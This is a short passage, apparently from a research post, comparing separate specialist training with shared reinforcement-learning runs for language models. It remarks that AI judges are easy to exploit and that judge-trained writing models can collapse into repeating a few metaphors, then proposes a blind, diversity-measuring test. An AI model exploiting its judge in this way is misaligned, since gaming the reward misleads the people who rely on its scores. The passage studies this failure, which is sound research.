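While judges are this easy to exploit, separate training seems safer for open-ended tasks, and a shared run seems to work well for checkable ones. Upstage's pipeline is close to this arrangement. But separate training alone doesn't keep answers varied, because a writing specialist trained with a judge can end up repeating the same few metaphors as easily as any other model.

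A better test would add writing and advice tasks to the comparison of mixing and merging, and use the same prompts and judges for both methods. Readers would rate the answers without knowing which model wrote them, and the researchers would collect many answers to each request and sort them into modes. Measuring variety after each stage, as Karouzos and colleagues did for Olmo 3, would show whether any narrowing came from the specialists' rewards or from merging.
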